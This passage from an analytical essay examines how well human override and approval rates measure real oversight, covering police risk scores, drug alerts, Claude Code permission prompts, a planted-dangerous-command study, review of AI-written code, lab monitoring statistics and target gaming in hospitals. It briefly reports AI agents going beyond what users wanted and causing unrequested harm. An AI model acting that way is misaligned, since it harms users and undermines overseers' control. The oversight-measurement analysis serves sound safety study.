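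It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth, because the police act on the score. When a woman with a high score suffers no further violence, either the score was too high or the police protected her. The Interior Ministry's book acknowledges this problem in its account of how researchers tested the questionnaires. Scores that are too low are easier to detect, because a woman the program rated low-risk may report another attack. The police could count how often officers had raised the score in such cases, but the count would leave out women whom a raised score had saved.

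Officers also influence the score before they agree with it. The 2018 version of the first questionnaire had 39 yes-or-no items, including whether the man showed exaggerated jealousy, and two officers can answer such a question differently about the same man. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may give answers that produce a high score and then have no reason to change it. In a later version, officers could raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high could not override it.

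Eticas also writes that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, but 95% is the share of scores that were left unchanged. A few officers may make most of the changes while many others make none. Both works take the figure from a 2014 source, so it predates the latest changes to VioGén. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

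Eticas mentions a more useful clue, another researcher's suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload rises. Busy weeks don't make the program more accurate, so if the override rate falls in those weeks while the cases stay similar, officers are probably giving each case less thought.

Polish job centers had a comparable system from 2014 to 2019. Staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the program scored each answer from 0 to 8. The total determined a person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, explains that staff could change the profile, but the system recorded the change and they had to justify it in writing. This gave a clerk with a line of people waiting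 a good reason to accept a profile she doubted.

HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that many clerks let the program decide, while others treated its profile as one part of a broader assessment and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. If a clerk made that adjustment by entering a different answer in the interview, the log would show no override, even though she had decided the result. *How Context Matters*, a study of oversight in the same job centers, finds that policy, the organization, staff professionalism and the technology all affected how well staff could supervise the program. A low override rate there could therefore have had several causes besides too much trust in the computer.

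### What someone who isn't reading would do

An inattentive reviewer usually takes whichever option finishes the task fastest. In the claims office, that means accepting the recommendation, so inattention lowers the override rate. In workplaces where overriding is faster, inattention raises the rate.

People can override a system without considering its advice. The best-known example is software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Overriding a warning and prescribing the drug anyway takes one or two clicks, while heeding it means reconsidering the prescription. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. A hospital should not take a high override rate as proof of independent judgment, because doctors who have stopped reading the alerts can have high rates too.

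But many of those dismissals are correct, because the software warns about harmless combinations and old allergies that no longer matter. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined alerts to doctors who treated outpatients and had reviewers judge a sample of the overrides. In the same clinics, doctors overrode alerts about kidney function and allergies at nearly the same rate, 78% and 77%, but the reviewers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

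The time reviewers spend on each case can show whether they are exercising judgment when the override rate can't. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, which is enough to spend two minutes each on only 1% of them, with no time left for the rest. The doctors' override rate, whatever it was, would therefore be very weak evidence about their medical judgment.

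A study of child-welfare workers provides more informative evidence than a low override rate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused some displayed scores to differ from what the formula should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff departed more often from these incorrect scores than from correct ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

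The fault had the same effect as deliberately planting many errors. It let the researchers separate overrides of incorrect scores from overrides of correct ones, which a single override rate combines. The result doesn't mean that staff caught most of the errors. An incorrect score here was also one that the program had miscalculated, not a wrong prediction about a child. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and county records. Reviewers who see only the score would be less likely to notice an error.

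### What users of a coding agent approve

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, asks for the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the 97% suggests that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

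The contrast makes it unlikely that users simply agree to everything. But it doesn't measure their attention, because plans and commands differ in how often they deserve a refusal. A plan involves choices that competent programmers disagree about, and it is easy to change before the work starts. Many commands only run a test or install a standard package, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

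When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate is almost useless for detecting whether users notice them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users catch one dangerous command in seven, and they reject 3% of all prompts. If they began to catch every dangerous command, the rejection rate would rise from 3.00% to 3.09%, and Anthropic would still report that users approve 97% of prompts.

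An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, the rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. This may be because users became more tired of the prompts, the agent became better at proposing acceptable commands, or the users who objected most stopped seeing prompts.

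Many users have arranged not to see permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely. The 97% figure is not evidence about the commands in those sessions, because nobody had a chance to reject them.

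### One dangerous command

Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

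Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, in which a second AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With so many testers, the margin of error on their refusal rate is about two percentage points.

| | The check blocked it | The check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers review commands after the automated check would have added little. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. In this study, the commands that the check missed were also the hardest for people to spot, so an organization that adds a human approver behind an automated filter may catch fewer of the filter's misses than it expects.

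The catch rate also fell during the session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognize. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who went through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

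The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A developer working on a company's live database would probably check more carefully. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and real developers face these prompts for months rather than one session.

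Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and prompts interrupt the long, unattended runs it wants customers to use. It published the study to explain why the automated check would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias in the design to explain, but an independent test on developers' own projects would give better evidence of its size in ordinary work.

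Such a test should also count needless refusals, which Anthropic doesn't report for either side of this experiment. In an earlier article, it reported that a previous version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic described the check as arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The 52 cases can't show whether careful people do better, since some were included only because an employee had refused the action.

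Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

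### Approving more and interrupting more

A user who stops approving individual commands may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study that came out in February, looked at how people's habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

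Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Newcomers approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, refusals at the prompt could fall even as oversight improves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often than newcomers. The increase of four percentage points nearly doubles the rate of interruption, but over 90% of turns still go uninterrupted.

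Whether people intervene more after switching to automatic approval depends on how many prompts they saw before. Suppose a user sees ten prompts per turn and independently rejects 3% of them. She refuses at least one in 26% of turns. If she then switches to automatic approval and interrupts in 9% of turns, she intervenes about a third as often as before. With only two prompts per turn, she would have refused at least one in 6% of turns, so interrupting in 9% would be an increase. An employer would have to add refusals and interruptions together to know whether intervention had risen or fallen.

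Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent this way in only about 3% of turns.

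Anthropic offers other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings steered newcomers toward approving each step. The most experienced users may also have worked differently from the beginning. The comparison covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day.

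People can direct the agent without refusing or interrupting anything. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. In 35% of all the cases where it stopped by itself, it was offering a choice between approaches. A user who picks the second of three designs has made a real decision, but a log of overrides would leave it out. (The agent still chose which designs to offer.)

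A fall in interventions is easier to interpret when the organization also measures how well the work turned out. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that staff intervened less because they had less to correct.

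Even so, a doubled success rate isn't enough to work out how much failures fell. If success rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by a quarter, which is less than the 39% drop in interventions. If it rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two-thirds. The intervention figure also covers easier tasks, and Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded. Estimating whether staff were still catching the agent's mistakes would require Anthropic to publish the failure rate and have people check a sample of the sessions that Claude counted as successes.

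### What to measure alongside the rate

Auditors can recover the catch rate in the two claims offices the same way they would for vetoes, by checking the overrides and a random sample of accepted recommendations. Let a be the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong, and m the share of accepted recommendations that were wrong. The catch rate is then

h = R·a / (R·a + (1 − R)·m)

The top of the fraction is the errors that examiners caught, and the bottom is all the errors there were.

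If auditors judged all 356 overrides and 200 of the accepted files in each office, they would find about one wrong file among the 200 in the office with the better program, and the catch rate there would probably be above 38%. In the office where examiners had stopped checking, they would find about 17 wrong files, and the catch rate would probably be between 12% and 27%. The first estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single error, but 200 files are enough to tell the offices apart.

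The office also needs to record changes in what reviewers can do. If the police are no longer allowed to lower a score, or a company turns off most of its permission prompts, the override rate before the change isn't comparable with the rate after it.

Without an audit, an office can still look for changes in the override rate that the program could not have caused. It could compare the first hour of a shift with the last, or quiet weeks with busy ones, if the mix of cases is similar. If examiners override 4% of recommendations in the morning and 1% before they go home, they are probably checking less carefully later in the day. A steady rate would not rule out inattention, because examiners may be equally inattentive all day.

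Random audits become impractical when serious errors are very rare. If one approved command in 1,000 is dangerous, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 contains none. A company that relies on its programmers to stop such commands would have to plant some in its own projects, including late in long sessions, when Anthropic's testers caught the fewest.

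## Whether software developers still understand the AI-written code they approve

A programmer can judge a dangerous command in seconds because it is usually a single line, but a finished change to a program may run to hundreds. The person who approves the change needs to know how those lines will behave together, including in situations nobody has tried yet. A team can lose that knowledge without any immediate effect on its output, because code runs equally well whether or not anyone understands it. Software teams keep unusually full records of who wrote, reviewed and approved each change, so a decline in understanding while performance figures stay steady should be easier to find there than in most other work.

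### A company that doubled its output

Developers normally submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

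A manager who saw only the company's pull request figures would have called the program a success. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are a rough measure of quality, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly.

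The review records changed much more.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change, because the company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 before. Human reviewers had commented on 39 of the 100 and now commented on about 65 of the 310. But the number without any human comment rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

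Even the figures on speed did not show this shift. The slowest pull requests took longer and longer to get through during 2025, and then the delays eased. He and his colleagues found that careful review was still slower than before. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

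None of this proves that developers understood less. A reviewer can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, and the developer who directed the AI may understand the code even if no colleague looks at it. The AI reviewer may also have raised the routine points first. When people did review AI-authored changes, they don't seem to have approved them without scrutiny. These changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

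The revert figures are weak evidence in the other direction, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and many developers would patch the fault instead. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. Developers who had just merged an AI-authored change became busier in general, not disproportionately with fixes. The study found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but its measures miss many defects and could not rule out other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

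So human attention to each change fell while the output and revert figures held up. The early stages of a loss of understanding would look like this, but so would a sensible shift of routine checking to AI. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer review. A company would then at least know whether it had chosen to leave a piece of code unread.

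### Comments per thousand lines

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before their methods could detect any AI-written code, with October 2025 to June 2026. They used code review as a proxy for understanding because programmers have traditionally come to understand other people's code by reviewing it. They also cited earlier research in which participation in reviews predicted the number of defects found after release.

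Bodkin and colleagues define the review rate as the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. Their comment rate is the number of comments people attached to particular lines in those reviewed pull requests, per thousand lines changed. Both measures exclude reviews by bots. The last two rows below are calculated from their published monthly totals.

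| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The comment rate fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for code without detected AI use and to 36% for code with detected AI use. The review rate for code without detected AI use stayed almost the same, so an organization that tracked only that rate would have missed the drop in comments on that code.

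Much of that fall comes from larger pull requests. Reviewers wrote only about a quarter fewer comments on each one, but the average pull request had grown by 65% where no AI was detected and had more than doubled where it was. The line count includes automatically generated files, which few reviewers would comment on. If these make up most of the extra lines, little review has been lost, but if most of the extra lines are new logic, people are discussing much less of what their software does.

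The June 2026 comparison between the two groups is also weak evidence of AI's effect. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use from traces such as a standard note that some tools add to each change. They found these traces in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave none, so the other group must include a good deal of AI-written code. The gap in review rates disappears when repositories (the separate collections of code) are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests, so a few very busy repositories seem to account for it.

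Bodkin and colleagues separately grouped 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which suggests that their owners used automated tools to submit them. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of the accounts' pull requests at the start but only 20% in June 2026. Among repositories that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so much of the decline reflects a change in which repositories were in the sample. The grouping is based on volume alone, and nobody checked whether AI wrote the code.

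Other changes in working habits could lower the comment rate without any loss of understanding. Reviewers may let an AI reviewer handle remarks about style, or ask the AI agent that wrote the code their questions directly instead of in public comments. The comment rate can also stay high while understanding falls, since reviewers can post comments that an AI drafted.

For companies that have transcripts of their staff's sessions with AI agents, Bodkin and colleagues propose four more proxies: how concretely people specify what they want, how much they question and redirect the agent, how often and how long they inspect its output, and how accurate and complete the documentation is. Inspection time would have been especially useful at the company that doubled its output, because it could distinguish silent approvals that followed a careful reading from those that didn't. Nobody has piloted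 most of these measures. Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures would not prove good understanding, and suggest checking the proxies against comprehension audits.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies have handed more of their programming to AI than most other companies have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a better measure of how much code there is to review. An engineer who once needed an hour to check a day's code would now need eight to check it as carefully. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on the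 company's work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic calculated the figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude's share was below 1% in February. In July, over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but none was fully autonomous.

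This figure shows who does the work but gives almost no information about whether people understand it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve a task that Claude "leads" and still not understand the result.

Success rates also mainly measure productivity. Over the six months to May 2026, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose from about a quarter to 76%. Failures therefore fell by about two-thirds, so even perfectly attentive staff would have had much less to correct. Anthropic reports that staff did correct, redirect and take over from Claude less often. However, a Claude model judges each session, and it counts as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. When an engineer misses a mistake, the session may still count as a success. The rise in success rates and the fall in corrections are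 therefore not fully independent evidence that the code got better.

The intervention rate is the only figure OpenAI publishes that bears on whether staff understand AI-written code, and it doesn't show why they stepped in. The other figures that Bodkin and colleagues list concern productivity, including the speed of experiments, researchers' use of coding agents, and the agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths.

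Anthropic's monitoring figures measure how much attention its AI agents' work receives. In August 2026 an automated system checked over a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers see the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. That may be enough to catch the most dangerous behavior if the ranking is good, but 50 transcripts are too few for reviewers to learn what the agents built that week.

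The most direct evidence on whether developers understand AI-written code comes from individual employees. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of AI-driven work, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, OpenAI's model, to read what the first one produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

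Bodkin and colleagues quote these few people's impressions to support their own proposal for audits, and the quotes don't show how common the experience is. Selsam may also understand an experiment's design very well without reading its code. A company could survey all its researchers about when they last read code they approved and whether they could explain it. That would show how many know they have lost track, but not how many have lost track without realizing it, as some participants did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

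Outsiders can verify little of this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Evidence of what staff understand might be easier to publish, because disclosing the share of engineers who can explain their own code would reveal no technical secrets.

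### Programmers stopped reading machine code long ago

Some people would not find Selsam's habits alarming. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which corresponds almost directly to the processor's instructions. Most programmers now write in higher-level languages, and a program called a compiler translates their code into machine instructions that they never read. Chan and colleagues use this history as an analogy for how AI could improve oversight, because higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. They note that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems.

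On this reading, a developer who directs an AI agent has moved up one more level of abstraction. She no longer needs to know how each function works, just as earlier developers stopped needing to know which part of the processor held a number. Even before AI, no single person understood every line of a large product. Developers relied on colleagues' code and on software from outside the company, and they kept control by understanding the design and testing the results.

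AI can also make work easier to inspect. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI system's work can be easier to audit than a person's because the system leaves extensive logs and intermediate results. An employer can also monitor an AI agent continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with staff. After running its automated reviewer on past changes, Anthropic estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on its claude.ai website.

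Automated review can catch bugs without helping developers understand the code. A developer who is told only that the automated reviewer found no problems learns nothing about how the program works. She would learn more by asking the AI to explain the code, as some participants did in Shen and Tamkin's trial. At the company that doubled its output, AI review partly replaced human review, so some of the effort that could have gone into understanding the code went into other work.

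The compiler analogy also leaves out how exact a programmer's instructions are. Code in a higher-level language specifies what the program should do, and a compiler that produces anything else has a bug. A request in ordinary English leaves many choices open. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to refund customers whose deliveries were late. She hasn't said whether "late" means after the first promised date or a revised one, whether the refund includes shipping, what happens if half the order came on time, whether a customer who already received a voucher also gets a refund, or whether the refund for a gift goes to the buyer or the recipient. If each question has two sensible answers, the agent could write 32 different programs, and all of them would do what she asked. Unless she reads the code or tests these cases, she won't know which one she approved.

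Programmers who stopped reading machine code could still read an exact description of the program in their own source code. They kept and corrected it, and could usually trace a failure to a line in it. A developer's instructions to an AI agent may be scattered through a long conversation that nobody consults again, which leaves the code as the only exact description. If she doesn't read the code, she has no equivalent of the source code those programmers relied on. Her position is much closer to theirs if her team maintains a precise specification, reads it closely and has good evidence that the code follows it.

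A team could check whether its specification is that precise by having two AI models build the program from it separately, then running both versions on the same inputs. If the results differ on 30 of 500 inputs, each difference means that at least one version has a bug or that the specification left a choice open. The inputs would need to include unusual cases, such as the half-delivered order. Matching results would be weaker evidence, because both models might have filled a gap in the specification with the same assumption.

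The team could also test its own understanding. The responsible developers would predict, without AI help, what the program does with 20 unusual inputs, then run it and compare. They would do the same for a program of similar difficulty that the team wrote by hand. If they got 18 right for each program, they would have lost little by not reading the new code. If they got 18 right for the old program and 11 for the new one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and they would probably have approved code they didn't understand.

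The planted-bug exercise that Lin and colleagues suggest would also measure how quickly the developers can find a fault in each program. That speed matters most on the kind of day the Anthropic employee described, when everything breaks and the AI's first explanation may be wrong.

The company that doubled its output could use the prediction test to check whether its developers understand the changes that nobody discussed in review. It would test them on changes that reviewers discussed, changes that reviewers approved without comment, and changes that reviewers never opened. If developers predicted the behavior of all three equally well, the lack of comments did little harm to their understanding. If they did much worse on the changes that nobody discussed, their understanding had probably been declining, and the company's merge and revert figures could not show it.

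## Do measures of control stay honest once people are judged by them?

If the company paid its developers according to their scores on that prediction test, the scores would probably rise but might stop measuring understanding. Developers could share the test inputs, or approve only changes whose behavior is easy to predict. An organization that judges people by an indicator of control may therefore lose the early warning that the indicator was meant to provide.

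Measures tend to become less reliable once people are judged by them, according to two well-known laws in social science. The first is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who studied British monetary policy, and the Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes a later version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The paper explains that people change their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

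A measure can become misleading in three ways once people are judged by it. They may falsify the figure, meet the target without achieving its purpose, or neglect work that nobody counts. All three happened when governments judged hospitals by their waiting times.

### Waiting lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. It wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days and included that goal in employees' performance contracts. The director of the VA's Phoenix system reported that 50% of new primary-care patients had been seen within 14 days in the 2013 fiscal year, up from 32% the year before. She received an $8,495 bonus and a 1.5% raise, which the VA later took back. Part of the primary-care doctors' pay also depended on how soon they had an appointment available.

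The VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, compared samples of appointments with the earliest evidence that each patient had wanted care. It published the results in an interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), and a final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

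| Primary care in Phoenix | Reported | Found by the watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | about 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, June to August 2013 | 86% | about 59% |
| Average wait in a sample of 226 new patients | 24 days | 115 days |

For existing patients, the computer measured the wait from the date the patient wanted. Many schedulers looked for the next opening, asked whether it was acceptable, and entered it as the date the patient had wanted, which made the recorded wait zero days. Of 40 primary-care schedulers and supervisors, 30 told investigators they based that date on what was available. For new patients, the computer counted the wait only from when staff created an appointment or added the person to the electronic waiting list. Some staff kept requests on paper for days or weeks before doing either.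 In April 2014 about 1,400 people were on the electronic list, and investigators found over 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

Some of the improvement required no false entries. Phoenix also tracked how many days ahead a doctor's third-next open appointment was, because the first two openings might come from chance cancellations. A doctor could score well on this measure by leaving appointments unused. The figure for new patients fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 in August 2013, when about 1,200 people were on the electronic waiting list. A Phoenix doctor wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" after a physician at another VA system asked him or her how Phoenix had cut its waits so sharply.

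The 14-day figure could even get worse when the service improved, so a manager who punished a drop could be punishing clerks for doing their job. The same doctor explained that the figure had dropped from 50% to 35% because clerks had become more efficient at taking people off the waiting list. They were filling appointments further ahead, so more of the recorded waits exceeded 14 days.

Investigators found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the lack of timely care had caused the deaths.

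### Targets that also worked

England's National Health Service provides stronger evidence that targets can improve the work as well as corrupt the figures. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each health organization, based on about 50 kinds of targets, with waiting times the most important. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of poorly rated organizations risked public shaming and dismissal.

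Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent over four hours in emergency departments, but from April to June 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were attending. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those countries had similar health services but did not attach the same penalties to a few key targets, and their reported waits generally did not improve.

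Patients' accounts suggest that the gains were real but smaller than they looked. In the 2004/05 survey, 77% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, up from 69% two years earlier. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%. Patients' memory errors are unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap. LSE, the university where Bevan works, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that the targets worked and that waits fell "sharply and steadily". Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because nobody had systematically audited the data and they could not tell how far gaming had offset the improvement.

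There were many examples of gaming. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to get under an eight-minute target. In the affected records, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and dropped just after, whereas accurate records would have shown a smooth decline. A national audit found that nine hospital organizations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, although some of those changes were mistakes.

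Other organizations met a target without achieving its purpose. Family doctors were supposed to see patients within 48 hours, so some practices refused to book appointments further ahead. Hospitals were supposed to see patients within four hours of their coming in, so some kept them in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Hospitals also had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

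The worst documented harm came from neglecting what the targets left out. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

### How people could game the indicators of control

An override quota would invite the same behavior in the claims office. Suppose that managers, worried by the fall to 59 overrides in the good month, require examiners to override at least 5% of recommendations. The inattentive staff would then need 441 more. They could change 441 payouts by a dollar each to meet the quota, leaving the number of errors at 239. If they rejected 441 recommendations at random instead, they would catch about eight more errors but make about 433 correct decisions wrong, so errors would rise to roughly 660. Even alert examiners would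 have to make 144 unneeded overrides, because they would find reason for only 356 with the improved program.

A minimum review time is just as easy to satisfy. If the minimum is five minutes, an examiner can open ten files, get a coffee, and approve them all when she returns. The log would show 50 minutes of review, though the files were open on an unattended screen for only about five. The office could catch this by comparing the total with the hours she worked. It could also look for the pattern in the ambulance records, in this case a cluster of approvals just after five minutes. Such a cluster would only justify a closer look, since some examiners may have slowed down to read.

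Judging people by a comprehension score encourages them to rehearse for the test. In a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, contractors whose pay depended on test gains taught pupils the answers to particular test questions. A software team could circulate the auditors' favorite questions with model answers, perhaps written by AI. Auditors could detect this by mixing old questions with new ones. If a team gets 90% of the old ones right and 60% of the new ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of what it understands.

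Testing examiners with planted errors can lead them to neglect the kinds of error that aren't planted. Suppose that examiners spend eight minutes on each file, four looking for wrong payouts and four looking for unfair denials, and that the two errors are equally common. By Lijo's illustrative formula, they would catch about 55% of each. If the office plants only wrong payouts and rewards examiners for catching them, examiners may spend all eight minutes on payouts. Their measured catch rate would rise to 80%, while the share of all errors they catch would fall to 40%.

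Outright falsification is most likely where the people being judged also keep the records. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the catch rate could tell examiners which files are tests. Fear can have a similar effect without any bonus, as it did when staff at the Texas City refinery did not report incidents.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Some organizations discourage overrides without setting any target. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration enforcement cases staff should act on next. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that staff accept or reject each recommendation and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". But officials reportedly have to explain a rejection in writing, but not an acceptance. The campaign group Privacy International challenged the Home Office's tools in its *ICO complaint against the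 UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025).

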